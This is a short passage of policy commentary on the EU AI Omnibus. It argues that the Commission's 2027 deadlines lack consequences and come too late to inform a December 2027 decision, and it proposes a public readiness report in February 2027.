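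Legislators can set deadlines for the regulators, with consequences for missing them. The AI Omnibus sets several deadlines for the Commission in August and September 2027, including one for guidelines on AI in regulated products, but there are no consequences if the Commission misses them. It has missed similar deadlines before. It published its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk in May 2026, three months after the final version was due.

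These dates are also too late to inform a decision about December 2027. If another delay took as long to pass as the AI Omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by late March 2027, and all of these dates fall after that. A public report in February 2027 on each standard, national authority and notified body would be more useful. If the report showed a gap, the Commission would still have about nine months to write a specification or take a government to court, and companies could see whether it did.
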